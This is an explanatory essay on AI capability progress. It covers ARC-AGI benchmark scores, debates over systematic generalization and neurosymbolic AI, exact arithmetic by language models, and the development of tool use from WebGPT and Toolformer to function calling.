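The red square moves toward the blue one until they touch, so the third row of the answer is B R followed by two blanks. A program that had learned to shift red squares one step to the right would match the first example but fail the second. Memorizing the correct rule wouldn't help with the next puzzle, because every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

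Chollet also expected that a system that solved ARC at human level would be useful in practice, because people could use a handful of demonstrations to program it for a wide range of tasks that normally take human intelligence. He called this highly speculative and compared it to Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities.

### Three ways to raise the score

GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020. Four years later, after models had grown enormously, GPT-4o scored 5%.

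The programs that set the early records worked by search. The winner of a 2020 contest scored 20% using a library of hand-written operations on grids, which it combined until some combination turned every example input into its output. With 100 operations, the number of possible programs grows from a million at three steps to a trillion at six. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the record was still only 33% by early 2024. It also reports that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, so about half of the test could be solved by brute force.

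That year, contestants found better ways to use language models. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, then ran them to see which reproduced the examples. He scored 43%. Other teams used test-time training. For each puzzle, they briefly trained a copy of the model on the examples and altered versions of them before it answered. This raised the record to 55.5%. The two methods tended to solve different puzzles, so several of the best teams combined them.

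Chollet and Knoop had by then founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the tests and contests. In their report on the situation as of December 5, 2024, they took the unclaimed $600,000 grand prize as strong evidence that no solution existed yet. Fifteen days later they announced that OpenAI's unreleased o3 had scored 75.7%.

The third method was long reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 made six attempts at each puzzle for that score, at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 a puzzle. Those costs are estimates that ARC Prize has revised twice. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI hadn't explained how o3 worked, but Chollet guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought much as the earlier programs had searched through operations, with each chain serving as a program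 written in English.

### Did o3 learn the puzzles beforehand?

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because Chollet had published those puzzles for practice and the scored ones were different. But under his definition of intelligence, the same score counts for less after more practice. In *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called the result a very impressive leap, but warned that practicing on ARC problems would have made the test easier.

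*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reported that the version of o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC and that its best reliable score was 53%. This doesn't settle how much training on ARC had helped the earlier version, because the released model also used less computing per answer and had extra tuning for chat. Its score was still about ten times GPT-4o's.

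### Harder puzzles, then games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It has the same format as its predecessor, but its rules take several steps, so people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of about 30. The released version of o3 scored under 3%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. In each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and makes one move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or even the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each completed level, up to a cap, as:

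score = (actions a good human player needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. At least two of the ten human testers finished each game.

These are the main scores on ARC Prize's tests. For GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, the other columns give the best score from each model's family.

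| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – | – |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3, unreleased version | 75.7% | – | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3, released version | 53% | 2.9% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – | – |
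| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 72.1% | 1.5% | – |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

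The first strong demonstration of a language model on the grid puzzles came in December 2024, and general release followed in April 2025. Performance was reliable by June 2026 at the latest. On the games, one model achieved a nearly perfect score within about a day of its release, if the adapted setup counts.

People disagree about whether the 99.9% score should count. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's features for long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history. Constantin (2026) credited the score to the adapted setup in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is another word for a scaffold). The setup does have a large effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup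 even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its score at maximum effort in the standard one.

But GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% eight weeks before Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter, so most of that rise must have come from the model. The adapter also worked across 55 games that the public had never seen. Scaffolds built for particular games do much worse on others. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

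### One ingredient arriving three times?

The three arrivals look quite different from one another when the dates between the start and end of each test are included, though all three look abrupt from the start and end alone.

On ARC-AGI-1, o3 was a real jump for general-purpose models but a much smaller one for AI as a whole. Language models had gained five points in four years, so AI Impacts' formula puts the rise from GPT-4o to o3 at about 56 years of progress, but that number is close to meaningless because models can improve a lot while still scoring near zero. The contest record had risen 13 points in the four years to early 2024. At that rate, o3's 20-point lead over the best contest entry equals about six years of progress, and at the 2024 rate it equals less than one. The contest entries also used about $10 of computing each, compared with $2,680 for o3.

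Scores on ARC-AGI-2 made no such jump. The odds that the best model would solve a puzzle grew about 50% a month from April to December 2025, and at about the same rate until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster, tripling every month from March to September 2026 by the same calculation, even in the standard setup. The scoring squares the ratio of actions, so a model that halves its actions quadruples its score, which exaggerates the final part of the rise. But ARC Prize found that models tended either to miss how a game worked or to play it about as efficiently as people. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure and admits it was wrong.

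Developers may also have learned to target the tests. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, believe that this happened with the first two tests, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, they report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's color code in its reasoning, translating 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. A developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gain came from targeting the tests.

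A model can also do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without being good at much else. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining, scored 45%, not far below the released o3. This supports the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems.

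Targeting is a weaker explanation for ARC-AGI-3. Its designers released only 25 games and deliberately made the hidden ones different and harder. Developers could still have built their own practice games. They had reason to care about the test, since ARC Prize announced in November 2025 that five AI companies were sponsoring its development.

Critics can also complain that Chollet replaces the test whenever a model passes it. ARC Prize openly calls the gap between AI and people a moving target, and Chollet's criterion for AGI is that nobody can still devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that criterion, passing any one test can't establish AGI. But he was planning new tests before o3's result. His 2019 paper had suggested interactive tests and tests based on unfamiliar games, and he had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022. When he announced o3's result, he predicted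 that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

Models probably gained a real but limited ability to handle new problems, and then got better at it, helped to an unknown extent by practice on similar tasks. If o3 had acquired the full ability that Chollet described in 2019, it would not have scored 3% on harder puzzles in the same format.

### What Chollet thinks is still missing

Chollet once said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He thought language models were drawing attention away from better ideas. After o3, he wrote that OpenAI's new models had fixed one basic flaw of language models, their inability to recombine their knowledge to deal with something new.

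His list of missing abilities then changed. In 2025, The Decoder reported that he wanted models to combine familiar concepts in new ways and to set and pursue their own goals. By January 2026, he and his colleagues were arguing that reasoning models work reliably only where they already know the field and can check their answers. They wanted new methods that separate reasoning from knowledge, since people can reason about things they know little about. They also wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten months later partly fits their account, since proofs can be checked, but calling such machines science fiction now looks too strong.

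After Astra's result, Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize still doesn't consider Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI's ability to improve itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

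### Did the models become more useful?

o3's gains weren't confined to puzzles. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reported that it also solved 71.7% of the problems on a test of real software repairs, and 25% on a mathematics test where no other model had reached double digits. But the public had to wait until the end of January 2025 for a smaller version, o3-mini, and until April for the full model.

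*ARC-AGI-3* goes further, claiming that the earlier tests signaled the arrival of useful coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex between late 2024 and late 2025. The timing fits, but training on long reasoning improved both puzzle scores and programming, so both would have risen even if solving puzzles contributed nothing to writing software. Chollet's more specific forecast, that people would program such systems by demonstration, hasn't really come true. People do give models examples, but they mostly describe what they want in words.

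The evidence from September 2026 is mixed. The ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, but Astra scored 61 on the broad index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6. Astra ranked clearly first on Epoch AI's index. Neither index measures accepted work or time saved. OpenAI has a test of economically useful work, GDPval, but EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that the company had reported no result for Astra.

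## Arithmetic, symbol manipulation and systematic generalization

Chollet's puzzles test whether a system can find an unfamiliar rule. An older complaint about neural networks is that they may fail to apply a rule to new cases even after training on thousands of examples of it.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the classic statement of this complaint. They pointed out that nobody meets native speakers who understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorizing a phrase book might have this gap, because they could learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the absence of such gaps systematicity, and argued that it exists because the two thoughts have the same parts and the mind has rules for combining them in either order.

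A network can learn both sentences, but it can also learn one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in a network's design requires it to learn both. They allowed that a network might carry out the operations of a symbol system, but in that case the explanation would lie in the symbol system, and the network would only be its hardware.

They also made a less famous claim about memory. People can handle longer problems with pencil and paper, and more memory can be added to an ordinary computer without changing its program. Adding memory to the networks of 1988 meant adding units, which changed the network itself.

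Gary Marcus extended this argument about minds to a forecast about machines. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) recalls that since his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he has considered three things indispensable: variables and operations on them, as in y = 3x + 2; structured representations, so that "horse rides astronaut" differs in meaning from "astronaut rides horse"; and records that keep individuals separate from kinds. He always wanted to keep neural networks, but he thought developers would have to join them to symbolic machinery instead of waiting for networks to learn it from data. The result would be a neurosymbolic system, which combines a network with explicit rules, programs or a logic engine.

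### New combinations of old words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the thought experiment into a test called SCAN. Each of its 20,910 commands has one correct series of actions. "Jump around right", for instance, means turning right and then jumping, four times. They trained recurrent networks, the usual design for processing language before the transformer, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

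| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it only alone | 90.3% |
| Series of 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it only alone | 1.2% |

The networks had trained on "walk twice" and "run twice" but couldn't carry out "jump twice". They did better on "turn left" because their training included left turns inside many other commands. Even there the mistakes were strange, with one network getting "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

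Lake and Baroni concluded that the fundamental component these models lacked was the ability to extract systematic rules from their training data. The networks did generalize when given more examples. After training on 32 different combinations with "jump", the best network got 88.4% of the other combinations right. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would not need any such examples.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization. Other researchers tried building structure into the network. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) described a network that handled grammar and meaning in separate parts and did substantially better than other recurrent networks. But a general-purpose language model eventually solved SCAN's longer commands without any new design.

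The method came from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The prompt had eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones and 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model splits this into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the method's accuracy as 99.7%, compared with 16% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

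The model already had most of the ability, as with the other prompting results from 2022. But people told it how to divide the problem, and SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, got a network to do this without such help. They trained a small transformer on many tiny invented languages, so that it practiced learning new words and combining them. On a new language, the network and people both got roughly 80% right. The network still failed when the answer had to be longer than any it had practiced.

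They wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. For engineering purposes this seems right, because a network with no built-in rules had acquired the skill. It's less clear that this answers the original argument, which was about why no human mind lacks the skill, because a network with different training would still lack it.

### How small mistakes add up

Long multiplication needs the same rules over and over, so it shows how reliable a system's grasp of them is. The answer to 74,829 × 6,153 is 460,422,837. The procedure used by Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, reaches it in 56 small steps, such as multiplying two digits and adding the carry. If a model gets each step right with probability p, makes its mistakes independently and never corrects one, then over n steps:

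probability of a right answer = pⁿ

By the same procedure, multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 880 steps.

| Accuracy on each step | Right answers after 56 steps | Right answers after 880 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 57% | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 41% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 92% |

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue against language models in general, because they write one piece of a word at a time and any piece could make the answer wrong.

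*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from experiments. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Going through the examples 60 times, at a cost of $50,000, didn't help. Dziri and colleagues inferred that the models were matching pieces of familiar calculations instead of learning the method, and that transformers might be inherently limited in this respect.

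Models that do arithmetic without writing out steps seem to work in an unfamiliar way. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models multiplication problems of up to three digits by four and allowed no written steps. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. One model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, and when it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, against about 44% by chance. People doing long multiplication don't make mistakes like that. The model had apparently learned the rough size of the answer and some facts about its digits, but not the procedure that connects them.

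The weak point in LeCun's argument is its assumption that a model never corrects itself. If a model gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step is 99.9%, and its success rate on the 56-step problem rises from 57% to 95%. Rechecking was one of the behaviors that appeared when developers trained models to reason.

### Kiwis and towers

Two tests from Apple became the best-known evidence against language models' ability to reason. In *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned grade-school math problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers. Scores fell for most models, though GPT-4o's barely moved. The researchers then added remarks that didn't affect the answer. In a problem about picking kiwis, they mentioned that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and several models subtracted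 five. Remarks like this lowered GPT-4o's score from about 95% to 63%. The score of o1-preview, a reasoning model, fell less, to 77%.

This is good evidence that 2024 models responded to the usual form of such problems, in which every number matters. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't follow rules, since a model that subtracts the five small kiwis has misinterpreted the question but done the arithmetic correctly.

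*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the same method works for any n. The models solved short towers but began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. Putting the method in the prompt made little difference.

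Compounding mistakes explain part of this. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time gets through 255 moves without a mistake only 8% of the time, even if it knows the method perfectly. But length can't explain everything, because one model made about 100 correct moves on a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed within about five moves on a river-crossing puzzle, which is probably rarer in training text.

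The most popular reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to limits on how much the models could write and said that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), dismisses it as an error-ridden joke written by AI. It was a joke, but the point about the river puzzles is correct, since six pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The limits on writing could explain failures on the tallest towers but could hardly explain failures on a tower of eight disks. When other researchers let models write a program to solve the towers, results improved greatly. A model that can write the program must know the method, so it failed because it couldn't carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

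### Exact calculation without a calculator

In February 2026, researchers at Google reported that leading models still couldn't reliably add long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer. Many of the mistakes came from shifting one number a few places before adding, or from getting a carry wrong when a column came to exactly 9 or 10. The carrying mistakes fitted LeCun's formula fairly well. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits.

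Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed most of its errors, although it sometimes didn't use the code or miscopied the result. Bie and colleagues thought exact addition without tools would require new model designs, data and training strategies.

Mohsenvand tested newer models on October 31, 2026, asking each for the exact integer without mentioning tools in the prompt. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens, including its reasoning.

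| Model | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers | Sums of 10 to 100 digits | Sums of 300 digits | Sums of 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 120 of 120 | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 120 of 120 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 120 of 120 | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 120 of 120 | 59 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Gemini and DeepSeek failed on the longest sums mostly because they hit length limits. Bie and colleagues discouraged the models from writing out their steps, while Mohsenvand allowed it, which may explain much of the difference between their results.

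Models' rate of uncorrected mistakes per step in multiplication has probably fallen at least a hundredfold since 2023. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether the models use Mohsenvand's procedure. If GPT-4 had used it, a three-digit product would have taken 30 steps, and a score of 59% implies about one uncorrected mistake in 57 steps. A model using the same procedure must make no more than about one in 25,000 steps to have an even chance of getting 20 out of 20 products of 20-digit numbers right.

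Claude Opus 5.5's scores on sums imply about one mistake in every 6,000 digits at both 300 and 1,000 digits. A model that was matching familiar pieces should get worse per digit as the sums became longer and less familiar, as GPT-3 did when Dziri and colleagues tested it on larger products. A steady rate looks more like a person following the rules and occasionally slipping. With only 20 sums at each length, though, the steady rate could easily be luck.

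None of these models gives the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. When GPT-6.1 Sol got a sum wrong, the answer looked just like its correct ones. Mohsenvand's own system, which runs on a laptop, does have a guarantee. A network with 0.8 billion parameters reads three squares of a sheet of figures, writes a digit and a carry, and selects the next operation. An ordinary program then moves it to the next three squares. The network gets no other input, so there are only 2,446 possible inputs. Mohsenvand checked them all and proved that a network that is right on every one is right on numbers of any length, as long as the surrounding program is correct. The system solved all 220 problems, compared with 23 for the same network without this training.

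Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee if each step can read the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. Certainty required a fixed program that controls the network's input, which is close to what Marcus had asked for.

### Proofs with and without a logic engine

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, is a clearer example of a neurosymbolic system. It combines a language model with a logic engine that derives every consequence it can from the facts in a diagram. If the engine can't complete a proof, the language model suggests adding a point to the diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has equal angles opposite them, the model might suggest adding the midpoint of the third side. A line from the opposite corner to that point forms two triangles whose corresponding sides are equal, and the engine can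 then finish the proof.

The engine alone solved 14 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. With the language model, it solved 25, about as many as an average gold medalist. GPT-4 by itself solved none. Few other cases separate the contributions of the two parts so well, and in 2024 both were clearly necessary.

AlphaProof, which followed in July 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Because Lean rejects any invalid proof, reinforcement learning doesn't reward arguments that are persuasive but wrong. AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of that year's six olympiad problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half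 hours.

A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limits. So the logic engine had brought this ability forward by about a year, but it wasn't necessary. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different and formal systems were improving too. In 2025 Harmonic's system also solved five of the six problems, with proofs in Lean.

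Since then the two approaches have partly merged. Language models now write many of the computer-checked proofs, including those for OpenAI's results of October 2026.

### Four routes to one ability

Exact symbol manipulation arrived gradually. In 2020, GPT-3 showed that making a model larger was enough to improve its performance on short sums. In late 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues had a model write a short program for each word problem, then ran the program to get the answer. This helped most when the numbers were large.

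| Route | First demonstration | Public access | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | May 2020 | November 2021 | About half of two-digit sums, with 13 billion parameters | All of them, with 175 billion |
| Written steps | November 2021 | September 2024, in reasoning models | 16% on SCAN with ordinary chain of thought | 99.7% with least-to-most prompting |
| Running code | November 2022 | July 2023, for paying ChatGPT users | 23% on word problems with large numbers | 61% |
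| Logic engines | January 2024 | January 2024, as code for researchers | 14 of 30 geometry problems, with the engine alone | 25 of 30 |

By October 2026 at the latest, models could reliably multiply numbers of up to 20 digits without tools. This alone had almost no effect on their usefulness, because anyone who needed an exact product already had a calculator. The broader ability to carry out long chains of steps without mistakes matters much more, but it improved together with reasoning training, so there is no separate jump to measure.

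Written steps also dealt with Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about memory. A model that writes down a carry and reads it back is using the text as memory, and it can add more memory by writing more, without any change to the network.

### Was the neurosymbolic camp right?

Marcus counts AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and ChatGPT's ability to run Python as neurosymbolic, and Chollet has said the same of any language model with a code interpreter. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus adds Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. He cites its leaked source code, which includes a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, and he considers this classical AI in the style of McCarthy's generation.

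His opponents had predicted that such combinations would be a dead end. Marcus recalls Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, comparing them in 2018 to putting electricity onto a gas engine instead of building an electric car. According to Scientific American, LeCun called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, said that adding hand-made symbolic parts was "probably a mistake". As a general rule this was wrong, since letting a network run programs was one of the easiest improvements anyone made. Marcus also cites an experiment at Tufts University in which a robot system with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural system. It also solved a four-block version it had not seen 78% of the time, while the neural systems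 never solved it.

But Marcus's forecast was stronger than the claim that tools help. He held that networks needed symbolic machinery and would not get it from data alone. The English-language olympiad proofs and the 20-digit products are evidence against that. Claude Code is weak evidence for it, since ordinary code with many branches surrounds almost every commercial neural network, and the network determines what program to write. Marcus himself doubts that attaching a code interpreter to a language model is the right combination for AGI.

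The rival interpretation is that networks learned to use symbols much as people do. A brain is a network too, and most people need paper for long multiplication. On this view, Python and Lean are tools the network has learned to use, as people learned to use paper.

The simplest way to compare these interpretations is to take the tools away. If a model with unlimited room to write out its steps, but no code or prover, loses most of its ability to follow exact rules, then that ability depended on the symbolic parts. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the symbolic parts are not essential for olympiad problems and ordinary multiplication. Nobody has published a similar comparison for long programming projects, where the model constantly runs code to find its mistakes.

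Looking inside the network would also help. Mohsenvand replaced the internal pattern for one digit with the pattern for another, and the output changed to match in 79 of 80 addition steps. Researchers could try the same with roles in a sentence, swapping the patterns for the lover and the loved in "John loves the girl" and checking whether every later conclusion changes accordingly. If this also worked for names the model had never seen in those roles, the network would contain something very like Marcus's variables. *Systematicity redux* explains why that would not quite refute Fodor and Pylyshyn: a network that is systematic because it implements a symbol system is not an alternative to symbol systems. The result would still refute the forecast that people had to build the symbols in.

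## Tool use and function calling

A language model on its own has only its training text and what the user types, and it can only write more text. It can't look up a fact, use a calculator or send an email. However well it reasons, it can't work out this morning's exchange rate or the contents of a company's customer database.

Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) made this complaint in *MRKL Systems*, a paper from AI21 Labs, which sold its own language models. They wrote that these models lacked, among other things, current information, private information and exact calculation. They granted that larger models would get better at arithmetic, but predicted that the models would never be as robust as a 1970s HP calculator. The 20-digit products of October 2026 make that prediction look doubtful. But more training can't solve the exchange-rate problem, because the rate keeps changing after training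 ends.

### Browsers, routers and loops

In 2021, OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that used a text-based web browser (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021). At each step, the model received a written summary of the question and the current page, and had to reply with one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. That summary was its only memory of earlier steps.

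GPT-3 hadn't been trained to use these commands, so people recorded about 6,000 sessions for it to imitate. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model. In the best version, the reward model selected one of 64 answers to each question. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, people preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the people who had recorded the sessions 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

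Karpas and colleagues proposed a more general design. A small neural network, called a router, reads each request and sends it to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a database or an ordinary language model. After training on one-digit sums, their router passed nine-digit sums to the calculator without a mistake. GPT-3 had got 80% of three-digit sums right and 9% of five-digit ones. But a router trained only on numerals got 16% right when the problems spelled the numbers out in words, and since the calculator was never wrong, all the mistakes came from misreading the request.

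*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined tool use with step-by-step reasoning. It prompted a Google model to write a thought and then an action, such as a Wikipedia search, before reading the result and writing the next thought. At checking claims against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for chain of thought without tools. On questions that required combining facts from several articles, it scored slightly worse, 27.4% compared with 29.4%.

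Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures on those harder questions. When the model had no tools, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of them. When it could search Wikipedia, invention caused none, but useless searches caused 23% and bad reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions, caused 47%.

ReAct did better in a text game about household chores, where it beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points after seeing only one or two examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this success to how closely the examples resembled the test tasks, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions. It reports that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt performance.

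### How Toolformer learned to use tools

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) needed only a handful of human demonstrations for each tool, compared with thousands for WebGPT, because a model with 6.7 billion parameters itself identified where a tool would help.

They started from ordinary web text, such as a sentence reporting that 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A prompt led the model to propose tool calls at likely places, for instance Calculator(400 / 1400) just before "29%". A program ran the call and got 0.29. The researchers then checked whether the result made the next few words easier to predict, and kept the call only if:

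L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's prediction loss when it sees both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its loss with no call and its loss with the call but no result. The threshold τ is the minimum amount by which L⁺ must be lower than L⁻ for the call to be kept. Because the comparison includes the unanswered call, a call isn't kept just because the wording of its question gives the model a hint.

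As a made-up example, suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 5% without the calculator and 60% with it. The loss on that word, −log p, falls from 3.0 to 0.5. Schick and colleagues gave the first word a third of the total weight and later words less, so if the loss on the later words doesn't change, the weighted loss falls by about 0.83. The call is kept with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 1.

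The filter made mistakes. On a web page urging readers to "catch this fast train to success", the model proposed a search that returned a Canadian pop single, yet the result lowered the loss by 0.92. Useful calls were also rare. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand for the calculator.

The researchers inserted the surviving calls into the original text and trained the model on it. When the trained model writes a call, a program pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets it continue. These are some of the scores, in percent:

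| Test | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3, about 25 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing statements of fact | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Math word problems | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Questions about dates | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivia | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

The first two columns compare the same model with its tools switched off and on, a cleaner test than most ingredients have had. The tools helped a lot wherever one call could supply what the model lacked, but only a little on trivia, where the search engine was crude and GPT-3 had more facts stored in its parameters.

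Toolformer could make only one tool call per question, so it couldn't feed one tool's output into another or reword a search that had failed. Finding a footballer's current club, for example, would have taken two calls, one to get today's date and then one to search, and most paid work needs far more than two.

### One request through the loop

OpenAI offered tool use to developers as "function calling" in June 2023. The developer describes each tool's name, purpose and inputs in a structured format. When a tool would help, the model writes a request in a matching format instead of an ordinary answer. The developer's program, not the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues.

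Suppose an employee asks what the March invoice from a supplier called Moreira comes to in dollars. In simplified form:

```
Tool description:  get_invoice(supplier: text, month: year-month)
                   Finds an invoice and returns its amount and currency.
Model's request:   get_invoice(supplier = "Moreira", month = "2026-03")
Returned result:   amount = 4200, currency = "EUR"
```

The model next asks a second tool for the exchange rate, gets 1.15, multiplies and answers $4,830.

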